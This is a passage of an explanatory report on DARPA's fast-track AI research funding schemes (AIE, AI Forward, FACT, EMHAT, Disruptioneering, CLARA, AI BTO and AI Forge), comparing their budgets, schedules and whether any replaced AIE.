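An officer might ask an AI system for the fastest route for a supply convoy when the conversation implies that a certain bridge is open, but nobody has checked. If a closed bridge would delay urgent medical supplies by six hours, the system should ask whether it is open before recommending the route, but if the delivery is routine and there is an easy detour, the question may not be worth the interruption. The hard part is telling these cases apart. A system that questions everything would waste time, and users would probably learn to dismiss its warnings.

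At least one FACT-funded team has published research. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) and *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) both acknowledge the same FACT award, an other transaction numbered HR00112490377, so they are evidence of only one funded project. ARPA-H, a health research agency, also supported *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, so that work cannot be credited to FACT alone.

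A third paper, *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025), defines positive friction as deliberate moves that slow an interaction to get a better long-term result. It is unconfirmed whether FACT funded this work, but the abstract closely follows DARPA's argument about frictionless systems and uncritical reliance, and the FACT-funded *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* cites the paper.

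İnan and colleagues sort friction into five categories:

- revealing an assumption, as in "I assume you mean the center of town";
- pausing to reflect, as in "Let me think";
- repeating an earlier statement for emphasis;
- giving more detail than the other person requested;
- asking a question, as in "Which drawer should I open?"

To test these categories, the researchers hired ten engineering undergraduates and gave them a short lecture on the subject. The students labeled 494 utterances from two collections of conversations, one about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants and the other about household tasks. The researchers dropped one student's data because of validation errors.

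The students often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest kappa was about 0.42 for the five categories and 0.38 for a finer set of subcategories. If two students would agree on 30% of utterances by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed on about 59%. The researchers describe the agreement as fair to moderate and comparable to that in some other studies of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same instructions, had a kappa of 0.50 with the students' majority vote but averaged only 0.34 with individual students.

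This is a problem for FACT because a system that has to add friction at the right moment is hard to train or grade if people cannot agree on whether a remark adds friction. The task may be somewhat easier in practice, since the system only has to recognize when an unstated assumption could cause harm, without naming the type of friction.

İnan and colleagues also report that friction helped systems model users' beliefs and goals more accurately and raised task completion rates, although it made conversations longer. Because part of this evidence comes from simulated conversations, it is encouraging for the basic idea but cannot show how a tired or hurried officer would respond to repeated questions.

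### EMHAT: simulating human-AI teams

Researchers have studied human teams for over a century, but DARPA says in *EMHAT* that there has been comparatively little progress in evaluating teams that include machines. A test has to cover many kinds of people working with many versions of an AI system, and AI systems are changing quickly, so EMHAT simulates the people.

EMHAT researchers use generative AI, expert feedback and AI-assembled knowledge bases to create simulated teammates with different characteristics. They have these teammates work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military operations, and measure how the teams perform. DARPA compares the simulated teammates to digital twins, which are usually computer models of particular physical objects, but the teammates seem to represent varied types of people more than specific individuals.

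DARPA wants measurements of how often a team completes its task, relative to a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to the simulated person's behavior. That behavior can include explicit signals, such as asking for more time, or implicit ones, such as answering more slowly.

DARPA's summary does not define the baseline, and the choice of baseline could change the conclusion. Suppose people alone complete 60 of 100 tasks, an AI system alone completes 80, and the two together complete 72. The team does 20% better than people alone but 10% worse than the AI alone. A study that compared the team only with people would not show that teaming had made the AI less effective.

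The larger difficulty is that simulated people may not behave enough like real ones. A language model playing a soldier may be too patient, too articulate or too willing to follow advice. If the simulated soldier and the AI teammate run on similar models, they may also understand each other better than a real soldier and an AI would. Researchers would need to compare at least some simulated teams with real ones before relying on the results. Even without that comparison, simulations could help find failures to investigate with people.

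### Did AI Forward replace AIE?

AI Forward is newer than AIE, both deal with AI research, and AIE's last known program announcement has closed. These facts are not enough to conclude that AI Forward replaced AIE, because that conclusion depends on several premises, most of which are false.

AI Forward is broadly the successor to AI Next, the campaign that included AIE. DARPA has marked AI Next as complete and presents AI Forward as building on it. Griffin writes that AI Next "formally gave way" to AI Forward, but no record of a formal handover has turned up.

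AIE continued after AI Next ended. DARPA renewed it three weeks after the second AI Forward workshop, as Cooper reported in *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative* (2023), and again in December 2024.

A replacement would also have to put research teams under contract, as AIE does, and AI Forward never did this. Griffin correctly notes that AI Forward is not itself a call for proposals, but overstates its role by calling it the umbrella under which I2O organizes AIE calls. AIE is more than four years older than AI Forward, and 15 of the 18 identifiable AIE calls came before the first AI Forward workshop.

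The timing also does not suggest that AI Forward replaced AIE. AIE's last known announcement closed more than two years after the workshops, and nothing found from late 2025 shows AI Forward expanding as AIE lapsed. In February 2026, Griffin still told readers that AIE calls could appear at any time, although AIE apparently had no open program announcement by then.

There is much better evidence that AI Forward supplied most of AIE's topics for a time. All three known calls under the 2023 program announcement came from the workshops. Some calls may be missing from the record, but AI Forward was clearly a major influence on AIE in late 2023 and early 2024. If anything has since taken over AIE's role, it is more likely to be a scheme that funds projects, such as AI Forge, which DARPA was setting up in June 2026.

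## How AIE compares with Disruptioneering and other fast-track schemes

DARPA has had at least one other quick way to fund AI research since AIE began. Disruptioneering, on which DARPA modeled AIE, started a year earlier, and DARPA was still issuing calls under it in October 2026, ten months after AIE's last known program announcement closed. AI Forge, a program for university research, began in 2026. Both cover subjects that AIE might once have handled, so it is easy to mistake either for AIE's replacement.

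### Disruptioneering and what AIE took from it

The Defense Sciences Office (DSO) started Disruptioneering on August 11, 2017, because its ordinary contracts took too long. In DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017), DSO's Kristen Fuller explained that work on a program often began six months or more after proposals arrived, while program managers have only three to five years to pursue their ideas. A six-month wait uses up a tenth to a sixth of that time.

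DSO planned "mini-programs" with total budgets of $5 million or less. It wanted to get from idea to contract award in under 90 days at first, and eventually in under 75. Applicants might have as few as 30 days to respond, and the technical part of a proposal could not exceed eight pages. A first phase of three to six months would test the idea, and a second phase of 12 to 15 months would follow if the results justified it. One of the first two programs looked for new mathematics for designing mechanical systems. The other studied how well low-frequency electromagnetic waves could form 3-D images through walls, ground and fog.

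AIE kept Disruptioneering's short calls, standard templates, two phases and 90-day promise. The main difference is that Disruptioneering belongs to DSO, which can use it for any science in its remit, whereas DARPA opened AIE to all its offices but only for AI. DSO's $5 million limit covered a whole program, while AIE's $1 million limit covered one award, so a DSO mini-program could have paid for five awards of AIE's maximum size.

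By 2025, AIE may have become less of an agency-wide scheme in practice. *Navigating DARPA with DARPAConnect* (Resig, 2025), a presentation for organizations new to the agency, has a slide that lists "AI Explorations" as small awards through the Information Innovation Office (I2O), Disruption Opportunities through DSO, and "Microsystems Explorations" through the Microsystems Technology Office. The AIE entry is only one line, and at least four offices had used AIE in earlier years, so it could be a shorthand for newcomers.

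### The 2025 rules

DSO's current rules are in DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (DARPA-PA-25-07), dated September 30, 2025. DSO now aims to start an investment less than 120 days from "idea inception", which a footnote defines as the date when the call appears on SAM.gov. The footnote makes clear when the period starts for Disruptioneering, which AIE's documents left ambiguous.

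It also makes the promised time limit longer than the one from 2017, by 30 days if DSO counted from the posting date then too, and by more if DSO counted from the idea.

DSO's calls can stay open for up to 60 days, twice the maximum in AIE's later rules. The two schemes' written rules otherwise look very similar, including the fixed milestones and the order of the evaluation criteria. The largest remaining difference is that DSO sets the funding ceiling and project length in each call, and may ask for one phase instead of two. DARPA's *Cathode Advancements in Science and Technology for Oxygen Resistance (CASTOR)* (2026), a call for parts for satellite thrusters that take in the thin air of very low orbits, set a ceiling of $900,000. Another call under the same announcement offered more than twice that.

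The announcement's printed closing date is September 29, 2026, but DARPA published another call under it, Liquid Surge, on October 14, with proposals due on December 14. DARPA presumably extended the announcement, as it did with AIE's in 2024. A printed closing date is therefore weak evidence that a scheme has stopped. The case that AIE has lapsed also rests on the absence of any later call.

### Physics of AI and CLARA

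DARPA can also solicit AI research outside AIE. In 2018, it used a Disruption Opportunity for Physics of AI, which sought AI systems with built-in scientific and mathematical knowledge. Military data can be sparse, noisy or incomplete, and this knowledge can make up for some of the missing examples. For instance, a system that contains the law of gravity can estimate the rest of a falling object's path from a few radar readings.

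The project would probably have met AIE's loose definition of third-wave AI. Route Fifty reported the same figures as AIE's: two phases, 18 months and "a total of $1 million". The article reads as if that sum covered the whole program, but it was more likely the limit for each award, as in DSO's later calls.

DSO posted a second example, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), on February 10, 2026. CLARA aims to join machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions logically from explicit rules. DARPA's *CLARA* argues that the AI industry mostly tacks reasoning components onto a large language model or a similar system, and that the result offers only weak assurance. The call text in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans".

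CLARA's central distinction is between tacked-on and integrated reasoning. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that tacked-on reasoning often looks like a learning model sending requests to an outside reasoning system. CLARA requires reasoning to be in "the guts" of the model, both when it learns and when it produces answers.

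Suppose a hospital system suggests drug doses, and a rule halves the dose for patients with poor kidney function. In a tacked-on design, the model proposes a dose and a separate checker applies the rule. The checker can block a bad dose, but it cannot show how the model arrived at it. In an integrated design, the rule is one of the steps that produce the dose, and a doctor can follow those steps from the test result to the recommendation.

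Even then, a proof only guarantees that the conclusion follows from the inputs. If a neural network misreads the kidney test, the dose can be wrong even though the proof is valid. When a questioner asked about a related problem, learning systems that produce badly calibrated probabilities, DARPA answered that it wanted inferences to include probabilities and information about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. It wanted something similar from Enabling Confidence, an AIE call, in 2022.

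CLARA awards are capped at $2,000,000 for both phases combined, double AIE's ceiling. Up to $60,000 of that depends on winning two hackathons, and teams must pay for their own computing. One questioner described CLARA as a two-year program, and DARPA did not correct this. If that is right, a maximum award pays about $83,000 a month, compared with about $56,000 for a maximum AIE award spread over 18 months.

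### How fast are the fast-track schemes?

DSO published target dates for CLARA, so its schedule can be checked against the 120-day promise. Proposals were originally due on April 10, 2026, with awards targeted for June 9, according to Granted AI. That was 119 days after posting, just inside the limit. DARPA then amended the call, moving the deadline to April 17, the target award date to June 16 and the expected start to June 22. The new award target was 126 days after posting, six days over the limit. The amended deadline also kept the call open for 66 days, past the 60-day maximum.

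No award date for CLARA has turned up, so it is unclear whether DSO met even the later target.

The Biological Technologies Office planned much faster awards in 2024. DARPA's *Strategic Catalyst Announcement for AI BTO* (2024) offered $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 for AI research in biology lasting at most six months. Applicants first sent in a white paper of up to five pages, and the best would present their ideas in person on December 5 and 6. DARPA planned to issue agreements the same day or the next, and winners would have about two hours to sign, with no negotiation expected.

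The office had $4.5 million and said it might fund up to 45 projects, which is enough for that many only if every project receives the minimum award. At the maximum award, it could fund only 15.

The schedules of AI BTO, CLARA and REPO (the 2020 AIE call on old engineering files) look more alike when measured from the date each call was posted.

| Call | Days for applicants | Days for DARPA | Total |
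|---|---|---|---|
| REPO (AIE, 2020) | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| AI BTO (2024), to first pitch day | 28 | 57 | 85 |
| CLARA (2026), original schedule | 59 | 60 | 119 |
| CLARA (2026), amended schedule | 66 | 60 | 126 |

For all three calls, DARPA planned to take about two months to choose the winners and settle terms. The REPO and CLARA schedules differ mainly in the time given to applicants. The longer schedule originally gave them 30 more days and gave DARPA two more, so it may be better for a university or small company that has to find partners. AI BTO's process, which ended in a same-day award, was planned to take about as long as REPO's. These are planned dates for only three calls, and DARPA may have missed any of them.

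### AI Forge

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026. They developed it with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also works on AI testing. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge argued that companies have the largest models and the computing power, while universities have deep research and new talent. Some risky research needs both, so neither side can easily do it alone.

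*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes a plan in which universities do the research, frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) supply model credits and computing, and government bodies contribute problems and realistic data. DARPA began with three themes: AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The specific topics came from a January 2026 workshop that led to a list of 15 research challenges. Eight frontier companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defense and intelligence agencies took part.

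DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", lasting up to a year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform. Applicants had to leave cloud computing out of their main cost estimate, so the cap is hard to compare with CLARA's $2 million, which teams also use to buy cloud computing.

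A university can submit one abstract per round, on one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the program, passes the abstracts to a governing council that DARPA leads with NSF. The council picks some teams for a pitch day and then chooses the winners, who sign subcontracts with Riverside Research. Calls are roughly six months apart, which is the interval behind the "6-month venture cycles" in Marge's slides. Projects run for 12 months, so a second group could start while the first is halfway through.

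DARPA does not appear to have promised a specific number of days from call to award. But it did ask in its request for information whether universities had ever completed a comparable subcontract within 30 days of selection, so it evidently cares about speed.

Nearly 130 universities responded to that request. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed by late August 2026, but the platform listed no active projects. A November copy of GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists challenges for a second round and a fourth theme, AI Assurance. It still gives October 23, a month earlier, as the release date for the next schedule, so the site may lag behind the program. No list of winners has turned up.

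AI Forge belongs to the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the new name for I2O. DARPA (2026) announced the change on May 20, reviving the name of a 1960s office that helped start research on AI and computer networks. DARPA paused I2O's general call for proposals during the transition and planned to issue a revised one within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026). The reorganization probably did not cause AIE's lapse, since AIE's last known announcement closed more than five months before the new name took effect.

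Marge also connects AI Forge with AIE. DARPA lists FACT and EMHAT, two of the AIE projects that grew out of AI Forward, among Marge's programs, but the list does not show whether Marge ran them from the start.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Office | Topics | Ceiling | Length | Promised speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIE (2018) | Any DARPA office | AI | $1 million per award | Up to 18 months | Under 90 days, best read as from posting |
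| Disruptioneering (2017) | DSO | Any DSO science | $5 million per program | 15 to 21 months | Under 90 days from idea inception, later under 75 |
| Disruptioneering (2025 rules) | DSO | Any DSO science | Set in each call | Set in each call | Under 120 days from posting |
| AI BTO (2024) | Biological Technologies Office | AI in biology | $300,000 per award | Up to 6 months | Same or next day after the pitch |
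| AI Forge (2026) | IPTO, with NSF | Published AI security challenges | $3 million or more; $1.5 million in the first round | Up to 1 year | No figure found |

Resig's 2025 list also includes Advanced Research Concepts, described only as "rapid, limited, and targeted efforts". The list gives no office, ceiling or length for them, so the table omits them.

### Has CLARA or AI Forge taken over from AIE?

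CLARA is a single call on one topic, so it cannot replace AIE, which produced at least 18 calls. Disruptioneering as a whole is a more plausible replacement, because DSO can use it to fund the same kind of AI study. DSO used AIE in 2018 for AIRA, its call for an AI research associate, but AIE apparently had no open program announcement when DSO posted CLARA, so DSO may have had little choice of scheme. However, Disruptioneering is DSO's own scheme, and DARPA's other offices would need another route. DSO was also already using Disruptioneering to call for AI research in 2018, so CLARA is poor evidence that the scheme recently took over from AIE.

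AI Forge is closer to AIE in function. It funds short, risky AI projects through repeated calls and is based in the office that Resig associated with AIE. It also gathers the research ideas it funds, whereas AI Forward gathered ideas at workshops and left AIE to fund them.

AI Forge is also much narrower than AIE. Only a US university or military academy can lead an AI Forge project, with companies limited to a supporting role, whereas a start-up with an untested idea could lead an AIE project. The topic must also match a published challenge, so a project like µBRAIN, the AIE call on computing methods inspired by small insects, would have no obvious place in AI Forge.

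DARPA has not presented AI Forge as AIE's successor. An October 2026 copy of DARPA's *AI Forge* does not mention AIE and traces the program's priorities to America's AI Action Plan, a 2025 White House policy document. A shared manager and a similar function make some continuity between the programs likely, but they do not show that AI Forge replaced AIE.

A seedling may be the nearest remaining option for a company with a small AI idea outside DSO's calls. Resig describes seedlings as six-to-nine-month projects that move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". DARPA already listed them as an entry point alongside AIE in July 2025, so they did not replace AIE either.
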